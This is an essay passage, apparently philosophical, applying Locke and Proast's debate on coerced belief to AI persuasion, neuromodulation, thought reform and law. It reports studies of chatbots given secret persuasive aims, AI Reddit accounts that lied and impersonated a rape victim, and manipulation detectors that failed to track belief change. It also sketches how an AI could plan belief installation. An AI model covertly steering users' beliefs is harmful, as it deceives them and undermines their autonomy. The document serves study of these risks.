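The researchers recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot the researchers had built, with web search, voice and the other features of commercial chatbots. It secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have a settled opinion of it and because it fits into everyday conversations about jobs and money. Both should have made users easier to persuade.

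After four weeks in which everyone got used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used the biased version. Its hidden instructions were to bring up the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. (The others chatted about autumn.)

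| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. If small nudges added up, the effect should have grown from week to week, but it did not.

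Velez and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The biased chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of its users had not seen the policy mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered it. Even among people with whom the chatbot argued at least once, the estimated shift was only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument.

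Timing probably also explains some of the difference. People who had the open conversation answered the questions right after it, while users of the biased chatbot might have seen its last remark weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the policy in the day before the final survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, nearly three times the average. This is only weak evidence, because they were not a random group. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was so small, and nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

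An earlier test on the same chatbot suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The secret argument moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of remarks about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost vanished after nine.

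Users of the biased chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than other users rated the ordinary version, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and more customers would notice and leave. Velez and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is reassuring about companies with competitors, but a ruler who had banned the competing assistants would not have to worry about customers leaving.

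Even these participants had agreed to join a study and knew that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand.

### Why hidden persuasion did better elsewhere

Other researchers have found much larger effects from AI systems with hidden aims. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. When an ordinary search engine listed these near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" made no clear difference. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide the promotion, the figure fell by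 a third to 40.7%, much as Velez and colleagues would expect, but hardly anyone could then tell which books it had promoted.

These readers had come to choose a book, so the chatbot never had to wait for a chance to persuade them. Few of them can have felt strongly about the books beforehand, or even afterwards, since about two thirds gave up their choice for a dollar. Influencing a choice like that is much easier than changing a conviction.

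*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of an AI with hidden aims to change people's beliefs. Each of 1,035 people picked a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. In some conversations the model had a secret aim related to the question, for instance to convince the person that even high-risk investments are generally worthwhile. The researchers measured the person's belief in that statement before and after the conversation. They also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI with hidden aims shifted towards harmful financial and emotional choices.

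Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations, and found that the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. This limits what we can expect from the outside audits that Velez and colleagues recommend. An auditor might well discover that an assistant had begun to favour a creed, but could not tell from its wording how many people it had convinced.

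Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The analysis covered 616 people. Some talked to a model with instructions to hold one of these positions, though not to persuade anyone of it. Their opinions moved towards the model's position, and moved further when the model was on the feminist side. Opinion also moved towards the feminist side when the model had no assigned position, which suggests that training had given the model a feminist lean. If so, a ruler might be able to change opinion without ordering an assistant to persuade anybody, by influencing how a company trains it and letting people ask their own questions.

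In all three studies, the researchers made sure the conversation was about the subject they were studying, and they measured the result immediately afterwards. In the eight-week experiment, users chose what to talk about. This explains most of the difference in results without assuming that one of the findings is wrong. The studies also measured different things, from choosing a book to holding an opinion about feminism, so the sizes of their effects are only roughly comparable.

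One experiment used people who had never agreed to take part in research. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts apparently did better at changing minds than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch thinks this makes the study unethical but more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. But users of this forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, so they had agreed to hear arguments, though not from an AI or from liars.

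### People who will not listen

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems can win debates but "can't make you listen". In the 2026 American midterm elections, a few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. At most about three in every thousand targeted voters therefore talked for that long, but an hour is four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments where Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than expert debaters.

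Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered their attention and probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly. He adds that foreign governments have used ChatGPT for propaganda with almost no success. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. He also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms and still fell short of their polls. This evidence is weak, since an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things decide elections. The response rates are stronger evidence. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives a similar figure, reporting that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

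Simon makes a similar argument about cost. An AI can argue with one more voter for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach that voter. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest, given how much better the AI argues.

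The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* offers a reply. It argues that an AI could influence someone's allies and nearly all the information they see, and that they might be unable to avoid it even if they tried. The eight-week experiment counts somewhat against this, because the chatbot was in contact with its users every week and still rarely had an opportunity to persuade them. But the experiment tested one restrained assistant and left users' friends, newspapers and other software unchanged. If a user's friends and newspaper had all been discussing basic income, she would have brought it up with the chatbot herself.

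The lack of listeners also limits some persuaders much more than others. The campaigns, propagandists and companies in these examples all had to ask for people's attention, and most people said no or changed the subject. A government runs schools, prisons and benefit offices, and it can require people to attend and can decide what they must discuss there.

### What a fine could add

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because "chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion". A magistrate can, by penalizing people who refuse to listen. In 1690 Proast had little evidence that penalties would make people listen, or that arguments would then convince them. AI provides some evidence for the second claim, since people who sit through a conversation with a chatbot often change their answers.

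AI and penalties together could therefore change the mind of someone whom neither would change alone. An AI advocate can give a dissenter reasons to think the official creed true, but she will probably never start the conversation. If the law fines her for missing it, she has a motive to attend, and the advocate can then argue with her. She might end up believing the creed because of a penalty, even if Locke is right that penalties themselves convince nobody.

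The advocate also makes it easier to answer Locke's objection that a magistrate cannot tell who has really considered the matter. Attendance at church proves little, because a man can sleep through a sermon, but he has to reply to keep a conversation going, and the software can record that he did. A law could require everyone, conformists included, to complete one conversation a week, and require nothing more whether or not they agreed. People determined not to engage would type "I see" every two minutes. If the software had to judge whether their replies were thoughtful, Locke's objection would apply again, because somebody would be deciding who had considered enough.

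A ruler could reach a large number of people even without AI. A million fifteen-minute conversations take 250,000 hours, which a thousand full-time ministers could get through in about six weeks. An AI system could easily repeat those conversations every week. To do the same without AI, the ruler would need more than 6,000 full-time ministers, all of them arguing better than champion debaters.

AI persuasion strengthens Locke's objection that false religions can also use Proast's method. An unskilled minister with a weak case might have lost the argument, but an AI can argue well for whatever creed its owner prefers. Every ruler who adopted the method would therefore gain converts, including rulers with the wrong religion, who by Locke's estimate are the large majority.

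### A million people

Suppose that a ruler has a million subjects who do not share his view, and that an open conversation with his AI advocate would change the answers of 21% of those who have it. The number of changed answers is then

1,000,000 × *a* × 0.21,

where *a* is the share of people who attend. If the ruler merely offers the conversation and 1% accept, it changes about 2,100 answers. If he makes everyone attend and the effect stays the same, it changes about 210,000. Making attendance compulsory multiplies the result by a hundred without improving the AI at all. A biased assistant that everyone used would change about 10,000 answers, if the one-point effect is real.

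The figure of 210,000 is optimistic because it uses answers about a policy few people cared about, given within minutes of the conversation. If the effect faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured again months later, only about 31,000 of the changed answers would remain, though a ruler who can force people to attend could make them attend again.

The larger assumption is that the effect would be the same under compulsion, which nobody has tested. The 21-point effect comes from people who chose to join a study and received $10 for completing the final survey. Compulsion would add everyone who would have refused. Some of them are not interested in the subject, and might be easy to persuade because they have never thought about it. Others would refuse because they are firmly committed to their own view.

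Compulsion could also reduce the number of changed answers in two ways. It could make people pay less attention or argue harder, so that only a fraction *r* of the effect survives. It could also make a share *b* of all the people reject the creed out of resentment, when they would otherwise have come to accept it. The net number of changed answers would be 1,000,000 × (0.21*r* − *b*).

| Share of the effect that survives (*r*) | Share of people lost through resentment (*b*) | Net change in answers |
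|---|---|---|
| All | None | 210,000 |
| Half | 5% | 55,000 |
| A quarter | 10% | −47,500 |

A weaker effect would not by itself make compulsion pointless. Even at a tenth of the effect, compulsory conversations would change 21,000 answers, ten times as many as voluntary ones. Resentment is much more dangerous to the ruler because it can make the net effect negative, so Locke's later argument that persecution makes its victims hostile still has force.

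The evidence on resentment is thin and comes from mild cases. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about five percentage points. Most of those who had wanted their book still kept it. But these people had only been given a sales pitch. In Ballot and colleagues' study, participants were wary of a chatbot just because they thought it was an AI, and people threatened with a fine would have a much more obvious reason to be wary.

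Tomaino found that people argue less with an AI because they think they cannot change its mind. They would be right about an AI that argues for a ruler's official creed, since it would never give up that creed. They might then leave its arguments unanswered and drift towards agreement. But someone who is angry about a fine could still argue to defend her own belief, even with no hope of converting the AI, or she could stop reading.

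An experiment could estimate both *r* and *b*. Researchers would recruit people for a survey and tell them that a campaign group which favours some policy wants them to talk to an AI. Half would receive an extra £5 for completing the conversation. The other half would start with the extra £5 and lose it if they did not complete the conversation. The sums are identical, so the groups would differ only in whether they faced a reward or a penalty. In each group, the AI would argue for the policy with a randomly chosen half of the people and talk about something unrelated with the rest.

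The researchers would have to survey everyone, including those who refused the conversation, both afterwards and several months later. Among people who had the unrelated conversation, any extra hostility to the policy in the penalty group would estimate *b*. Comparing how far the AI's arguments moved people under the penalty and under the reward would estimate *r*. The experiment would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 12,500 in all, to detect a five-percentage-point difference between those two effects by the usual statistical standards.

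If rewards worked much better than penalties, a ruler could pay people to attend. At $10 each, a million conversations would cost $10 million, and he would need threats only to collect the taxes that funded them. If the two worked equally well, that would support Proast only weakly, because a volunteer who loses £5 and can leave the study at any time has far less to resent than a dissenter whom the state fines every week for her religion.

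## Can beliefs be changed without giving reasons at all?

A government that used fines to make people talk to an AI would still rely on arguments to convince them, and people can reject arguments. Modifying their minds directly would give them no chance to reject the change, and it would contradict Locke's claim that only "light and evidence" can change opinions. No one can do this reliably today, but governments and scientists have tried methods that come closer to it than conversation does.

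### Thought reform

After the Communists took power in China in 1949, they put much of the population through a programme of confession and group study called thought reform. An American journalist translated a Chinese slang term for it as "brainwashing". Several hundred Western missionaries, doctors and businessmen went through versions of it in Chinese prisons, and several thousand United Nations soldiers captured in the Korean War went through a milder one.

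The psychologist Edgar Schein describes the prison method in *Brainwashing*, a paper from about 1960. Guards put a new prisoner in a cell with several Chinese prisoners whose own reform was further along. These cell mates reviled him day and night, and if he was in manacles he needed their help to eat. He got no letters and little sleep. Only a sincere confession would satisfy his cell mates, but at first he did not know what to confess. Schein calls this stage "unfreezing". In the next stage, the prisoner began to see one or more of his cell mates as real people, tried to understand how they judged him, and applied their standards to his own past. A man who had written home about a trip through farmland might conclude that he had been passing economic information to an enemy.

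So thought reform did give people reasons, though it first made them desperate for one they could accept. The prisoner really had written the letter, but he came to judge it by a different standard, much as Pascal hoped that going to mass would change a doubter's standards.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners after their release, most of them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes a Canadian teacher he calls Jane Darrow, who spent more than four years in prison. Her captors chained her and once made her stand for 36 hours. She decided to put on "a convincing act of being progressive", but she had grown up in a strict missionary family and could not bear her own dishonesty. Over time the act became sincere, and after her release she told reporters that the Communists had been right to arrest her. Locke thought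 that forcing people to profess a creed would make them hypocrites. Darrow did become one, but she disliked it so much that she came to believe what she was saying.

Few of these changes lasted. Fifteen of the 25 came out openly confused about what they believed. Three or four years later, Lifton counted only one true convert among them, a Jesuit, and most of the others were more hostile to Communism than they had been before their arrest. Darrow had also gradually given up her new views. Lifton's sample may include too few converts, because two people who seemed converted when they reached Hong Kong refused to talk to him. But he had heard about scores of other prisoners and knew of only one or two more lasting conversions.

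Schein estimates that perhaps 50 Westerners went through the full prison method, and he too found lasting conversion rare. Among the prisoners of war there was "virtually none", although between 10% and 70% of the Americans collaborated in some way, depending on what counts as collaboration. His 1961 book, *Coercive Persuasion*, concludes that the camps were good at controlling prisoners and poor at indoctrinating them. Locke would have expected threats and rewards to have that result.

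These few conversions support Locke's concession to Proast that force can sometimes help to produce belief. But the method was hopeless as a way of saving souls, because it took several people working day and night for months or years to change one person's beliefs, and the change was usually temporary.

The poor results after release are less reassuring than they look, because the prisoners went home to families and newspapers that contradicted what they had learned. Schein thought a change would last if it fitted the person's other values and people at home supported it. Chinese citizens stayed in a country where everyone around them had to agree with the official line. Even so, when Mao invited criticism in his Hundred Flowers campaign, he received a great deal of it, and defectors said that people took part in the study sessions only superficially. But Schein thought it possible that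 the Chinese government had won over its population better than other totalitarian governments had.

### Magnetic pulses and belief in God

Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a magnetic coil held against the head to change activity in part of the brain. In *Neuromodulation of Group Prejudice and Religious Belief* (2016), Holbrook, Izuma and colleagues used it on the posterior medial frontal cortex, a region that helps people notice when something is wrong and adjust to it. Forty seconds of pulses reduce activity in the targeted area for about an hour.

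The experiment used 38 students. Half received the pulses and half received a sham version too weak to do much. All of them then wrote about their own death, which tends to strengthen religious belief, and read an essay by an immigrant who sharply criticised the United States. Students who received the real pulses rated their belief in God, angels and heaven about a third lower than the sham group did, at 3.1 rather than 4.5 on an eight-point scale. They also rated the critical immigrant 1.2 points higher. These differences are fairly large, at about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations.

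But the groups were tiny, and the researchers compared their beliefs only after the stimulation, so the students who got the real pulses may already have been less religious. Real stimulation is also mildly uncomfortable, unlike the sham version.

Holbrook, Iacoboni and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and a better design. This time the comparison group received real pulses to a region involved in vision, and half of each group wrote about their morning routine instead of their death. The average ratings of belief in God, angels and heaven were as follows:

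| Region stimulated | Wrote about death | Wrote about morning routine |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior medial frontal cortex | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Visual region | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The pulses were again associated with lower belief among students who had written about death, but made no clear difference among those who had written about mornings. The most natural reading is that thinking about death temporarily strengthened belief, and the pulses prevented this. If so, the pulses did not weaken these students' usual faith. This is uncertain, because the effect after writing about death was not reliably larger than the effect after writing about mornings, and Holbrook and colleagues advise caution.

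The effect on prejudice did not appear at all, but the critical essay was now about the students' university, which they may have cared about less than their country. The researchers had also excluded devout believers and atheists, so they did not test people with the kind of conviction that persecutors want to change.

### Psychedelic drugs

Drugs such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, might change convictions for longer. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who planned to attend a ceremony where they would take a psychedelic. Before and after the ceremony, participants rated statements about the nature of reality, such as that there is another realm beyond the physical world or that everything in the universe has some kind of mind.

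Among the 122 people in the before-and-after comparison, beliefs moved away from the view that everything is physical by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, the shift was 0.53 and 0.73 at the same points. These changes are small to moderate, but they lasted longer than most effects of talking to an AI.

The survey had no control group, and most of the 866 people who answered its questions about belief at some point are missing from the comparison over time. Those who felt transformed may have been more willing to answer again. Timmermann and colleagues therefore also used a trial with 59 depressed patients. Thirty received two full doses of psilocybin, and within six weeks their beliefs moved by 0.45 standard deviations in the same direction as in the survey. The other 29 took a standard antidepressant,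 and their beliefs did not change. However, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient because it counts only differences in the predicted direction.

However, a more recent study by Nayak and colleagues that followed people over time found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs, according to *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*.

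The other people at a ceremony may affect beliefs as much as the drug does. In the survey, beliefs changed more among people who felt emotionally in step with the others at the ceremony, and the strength of this link depended on how much they tended to conform to their peers. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* follows a man called Adrien through psychedelic rituals at Takiwasi, a centre in Peru. His experiences and his interpretations of them gradually came to match what the ritual specialists told him.

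### Loosening, suggestibility and installation

Three different powers over belief are easily confused. A Presbyterian in 1685 might be certain that bishops have no basis in Scripture. Weakening her conviction would leave her unsure about bishops. Making her more suggestible would incline her to accept whatever she next heard about them, whoever said it. Installing a belief would make her sincerely hold that God wants bishops. A ruler trying to save her soul needs the last result, and the other two are useful to him only as steps towards it.

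Some evidence suggests that people can weaken convictions without argument. The prisons certainly did so, though by brutal means. The evidence that drugs can do it is weaker, since studies disagree about whether the drugs change metaphysical beliefs at all. The magnetic pulses may only have stopped a belief from growing for an hour.

There is little evidence on suggestibility. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* found only two studies that had tested it for this class of drugs, both with LSD. One had ten participants and found an increase on one of its two measures. In the other, people on LSD moved further towards a group's opinions, but only when those opinions were already fairly close to their own, which suggests that the drug would be little help to a ruler trying to convert someone with very different beliefs.

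None of the stimulation or drug studies shows that anyone can install a chosen belief. Psychedelics may tend to move people towards certain beliefs, but the researchers did not choose which ones. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* quotes McGovern and colleagues, who think that if psychedelics change beliefs, they do so largely through the experimenter's suggestions and the person's existing psychology. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same dose and randomly assigning them to guides with opposite views about the soul. If people came out agreeing with their guides, the drug would be helping to install the guides' beliefs, which is much closer to what a persecutor wants.

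In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA gave people LSD, some without their knowledge, while searching for ways to control minds. As far as anyone knows, the programme never found a usable method, although the agency destroyed most of the files in 1973.

Thought reform comes closest to installing beliefs, since the authorities chose the doctrine in advance and a few prisoners sincerely adopted it. But it worked through months of discussion with other people, so it hardly counts as changing belief without reasons.

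### Why a single belief is hard to install

In 1975 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined surgeons who try to give an only child the belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. Somebody asks the man whether he has any brothers, he says he has one in Cleveland, and they ask the brother's name. If he has no answer, he will probably realise that something is wrong, remember that he is an only child and take back what he said. If he makes up a name, he will also need memories of growing up with this brother and an explanation of why his parents never mention the brother. The surgeons would have to add these too, or leave him to invent them.

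Religious beliefs depend on one another in the same way. Suppose a ruler could make a Baptist believe that infants should be baptised. She would still think that baptism requires faith and that infants have none. She might resolve the contradiction by dropping the new belief, or by deciding that baptism doesn't matter much, which the ruler would like even less. Jane Darrow's case fits this. She accepted much of Communist doctrine about the world, but she never believed that she had been a spy. "I never accepted this as me," she told Lifton. The belief conflicted with her memory of what she had actually done.

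A capable AI might make installation easier by planning the supporting changes. This is conjecture, and the studies of prisons, pulses and drugs do not test it. An assistant that had talked to the Baptist for years would know many of her beliefs and could work out which ones stood in the way. It might begin with the passages in Acts where whole households are baptised, ask her whether any of those households had a baby, and raise the question of faith some months later. If a drug or device that loosened convictions were also available, the AI could choose when to use it and be there to talk to her afterwards, work that took a cell full of people in thought reform.

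The plan is less likely to succeed when more supporting beliefs have to change. If installing a belief takes ten supporting changes and each has an 80% chance of working, all ten will work in only about 11% of people. But an AI that talks to someone every day can notice which changes have failed and try again. With up to three attempts at each, the figure rises to about 92%. This calculation overstates the AI's chances because it assumes that the attempts are independent, whereas someone who has rejected an argument twice will probably reject it a third time. It also ignores friends who remember what the person used to think and may question the change. Still, it shows why long contact and feedback could matter more than any single powerful technique.

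Most of this plan is conversation, so the AI would be giving her reasons, even if it chose them only for their effect. That makes the plan manipulation more than direct modification. Locke's broad claim about light and evidence would survive in a weak sense, since she would need something that looked like evidence to her, but that would not protect her from the ruler.

### What the law protects

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, separates inward belief from outward conduct almost as Locke did. States may restrict how people manifest a religion, for reasons such as public safety or health, but they may not restrict belief itself, even in a national emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, wrote in 1993 that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought.

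It is easy to promise absolute protection for a freedom that hardly anyone can violate. Article 18 forbids "coercion" that would impair people's freedom to have or adopt a religion, and the committee's examples are threats of force, criminal penalties, and restrictions on access to education, medical care or jobs. All of these threaten or penalise people who dissent. A household AI assistant that quietly favoured the official creed would do neither, so a court would have to interpret "coercion" more broadly to cover it, or rely on the article's general guarantee of freedom of thought.

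In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights mentioned "brainwashing" as a possible form of improper religious persuasion, but it ruled in favour of the applicant, a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted for talking to a neighbour about his faith. In 2021 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion, Ahmed Shaheed, proposed that freedom of thought should include freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. Deciding which alterations are impermissible is hard, because an absolute right against every influence that bypasses judgement would also prohibit a good deal of advertising.

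Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble mentions interfaces between machines and brains as a possible means of manipulation, so its drafters clearly thought that technology could influence minds in this way.

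However, the ban protects people's decisions and welfare more clearly than their beliefs. If an assistant converted the Baptist and she then changed churches, that would count as a decision, but a court would still need to find significant harm. The ruler would say that he had saved her from hell, which a secular court could hardly assess. If she changed her mind but went on living as before, the ban probably would not apply. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and many governments have described controlling religious minorities as a matter of national security.

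Laws on neural data mainly regulate reading the brain. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. California's definition covers information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system, but not information inferred from other sources. These rules therefore cover a headset that records a woman's brain activity, but they may not cover a device that alters the activity without recording it. They also don't cover an assistant that infers her religious doubts from what she types, although California separately protects data about religious beliefs.

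Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity as well as the information derived from it. When its Supreme Court considered the amendment in 2023, though, the case was about data. A former senator had bought a headset that recorded his brain activity, and the court ordered the American manufacturer, Emotiv, to delete what it had collected.

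## Would a belief produced by manipulation be genuine?

If the law does not stop a ruler from altering his subjects' beliefs, a defender of Locke can still argue that a ruler who hopes to save souls wants faith, and that a belief he has planted may be only a copy of it. Mendus (2008) considers this reply in *Religion and Toleration*. She grants Waldron that coercion can change belief, and cites George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which Winston Smith, broken by torture, traces "2+2=5" in the dust on a table. But she doubts that a persecutor can produce "the right kind of belief", the kind that pleases God.

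The reply replaces Locke's premise that penalties cannot produce belief with the premise that neither penalties nor manipulation can produce the belief that saves. A defender of this new premise cannot use Locke's complaint that forced worship is hypocritical, because a woman who believes the official creed is not lying to anybody, even if a machine put the belief into her head.

It is also not enough for Locke's defender to show that God *might* reject a manipulated belief. The ruler thinks the dissenter is going to hell as things stand. If there is even a one in ten chance that God would accept a manipulated belief, manipulating her improves her prospects, unless she had a better chance of reaching the true faith on her own. So the defender has to say what a manipulated belief lacks and why God would require it.

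### Reciting and believing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mendus another argument, that successful brainwashing might make someone sincerely state beliefs without genuinely holding them. People who sincerely say something usually believe it, but believing involves much more than saying. If the only child in Dennett's example sincerely said that he had a brother in Cleveland, but never thought of visiting him and was not surprised to find no photographs of him, he would be reciting a sentence rather than expressing a belief. The same would be true of a Baptist who, after brainwashing, sincerely said that infants need baptism but felt no concern about her own baby.

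This is a fair description of crude brainwashing, but not of a more thorough method. If the ruler's technicians also made the supporting changes, the Baptist would worry about her baby, argue with her old minister and take the child to be baptised. Her belief would then affect her thoughts and actions in all the ways beliefs normally do. An argument that relies on beliefs being difficult to install becomes weaker as the technology improves.

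In her lecture, Mendus avoids this problem by allowing that the belief is real. She suggests that God may want people to believe freely and willingly as well as correctly, and quotes the seventeenth-century clergyman Joseph Hall: "God loveth adverbs; and cares not how good, but how well." This is hard to reconcile with Locke's claim that belief does not depend on the will. If nobody can believe by choosing to, believing "freely" has to mean something else, perhaps coming to believe without interference from other people.

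Proast answered an argument of this kind in 1690. He wrote that if force drives a man to consider the true religion and he then embraces it, it "is not the less True, for being so embraced". He added that it is no less acceptable to God, who himself drives people to obedience by afflicting them. St Augustine had used the example of St Paul, whom Christ threw to the ground and blinded on the road to Damascus, and few Christians have thought Paul's faith inferior because of it.

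The point about truth does not help Proast, because nobody had claimed that a doctrine becomes false when people believe it under pressure. His comparison with God's methods is better, but it covers only part of what a modern ruler might do. He defended beliefs that people reach by considering arguments after a penalty has made them start, but not beliefs that they have never considered. Even Paul had evidence of a sort, since the voice he heard told him who was speaking.

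Upbringing is a more serious difficulty for Mendus. If God accepts only beliefs that people form without interference, he must reject most of the faith in England in 1689, because most people believed what their parents and teachers had taught them. She could reply that parents do not coerce their children into believing, but a ruler can also manipulate people without coercing them.

She does not rely on the argument herself. She says only that it "may be" that God rejects coerced belief. She then sets the matter aside because she thinks Locke's main objection to persecution was that it is "impertinent", meaning none of the magistrate's business.

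### Inquiring under duress

On Bou-Habib's reading, Locke's main point was that coercion cannot give people the right intentions, whatever it does to their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on this reading Locke wanted sincere inquiry, and thought that people who inquire only because of duress cannot be sincere. Suppose two men read the same book of sermons, one because he wants to know how to be saved and the other because an inspector will question him about it. The second man is not really looking for God, even if he finishes the book convinced. Bou-Habib extends the argument to morality, arguing that if virtue depends on the right intentions, a state cannot coerce people into being virtuous.

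However, people's intentions can change. A student who attends a lecture only because it is compulsory may be interested by the end, and from then on duress is not his only motive. Stanton describes an older Christian view that allowed for this in religion. It held that the Fall had damaged people's moral perception so badly that they could not turn towards the good without help. The magistrate might therefore turn them by force, in the hope that God's grace would then give them the right disposition. On this view sincerity can follow duress, which supports Proast's reply.

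Locke also probably did not require inquiry at all. Vernon points out that Proast was the one who insisted on careful consideration in the controversy. Locke was willing to let people "rely on the learning, knowledge, and judgement of some persons" whom they admired. Vernon distinguishes sincerity (meaning what one says) from authenticity (having made a belief one's own), and finds that Locke demands only sincerity. Someone who has simply inherited her creed can meet that demand, and so can someone whom a machine has converted.

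Proast also found it hard to insist on consideration. When Locke pressed him on why careless Anglicans should escape his penalties, he answered, according to Vernon, that they already held the right view and so did not need to consider it. His answer implies that upbringing is an adequate route to salvation only if it is Anglican.

Sincere inquiry gives people little protection against a dishonest AI. Suppose a mother who is worried about her baby's soul asks her household assistant about baptism. She is sincere, and nobody has threatened her. If the assistant answers with forged evidence, the fault is in the answers rather than her intentions. Her sincerity even helps the ruler, because someone who cared less about the truth would pay less attention.

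Bou-Habib's argument does count against direct modification, which involves no inquiry. But a machine that could install a belief in God might also be able to install a love of God, and it is not obvious what intention the convert would then lack. The defender would have to say that an intention does not count if somebody else put it there, which is the point in dispute.

### Believing for the right reasons

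According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vernon argues that people want to hold the right beliefs and to hold them for the right reasons. Since reasons, not force, should settle what people believe, nobody would consent to a system in which irrelevant considerations might settle it for them. His argument also suggests a test of genuine faith. Ferg and Hall cite a similar argument by Eric Mack about salvation. If a state gives people an incentive to believe a doctrine, they may be moved by the incentive rather than the doctrine. Mack concludes that a state might be able to coerce belief in general, but not the kind of belief that brings salvation.

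Proast could accept most of this, since he wanted fines only to make people listen to arguments. If a dissenter listens and is convinced because the arguments are good, he holds the true religion for the right reasons, and the fine only helped bring them to his attention. The right-reasons test therefore rules out Proast's penalties only if they distort how people weigh the arguments, as Locke said they would.

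The test works less well for beliefs that come from upbringing. A child believes in the Trinity because her mother told her about it. Her mother's word may be a good reason, since children do well to trust their parents about most things. But children of every religion have this reason, so it can hardly be what makes one child's faith acceptable to God.

A better answer is that how someone acquired a belief can differ from why she holds it now. When the child grows up, she can read theology, listen to objections and come to hold the doctrine for reasons of her own. But a manipulated adult can do the same. If a ruler made a Presbyterian believe in bishops, she could start reading Anglican theologians soon afterwards, and within a year she might hold the belief for the best reasons that Anglicans have. The ruler would already have biased her mind in favour of those reasons, but the child's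 parents also biased her mind, over many years.

Influences other than upbringing also work this way. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences may shape people's attitudes by bypassing their capacity to assess them. If bypassing always made a belief spurious, few people would have many genuine ones.

### Ann and Beth

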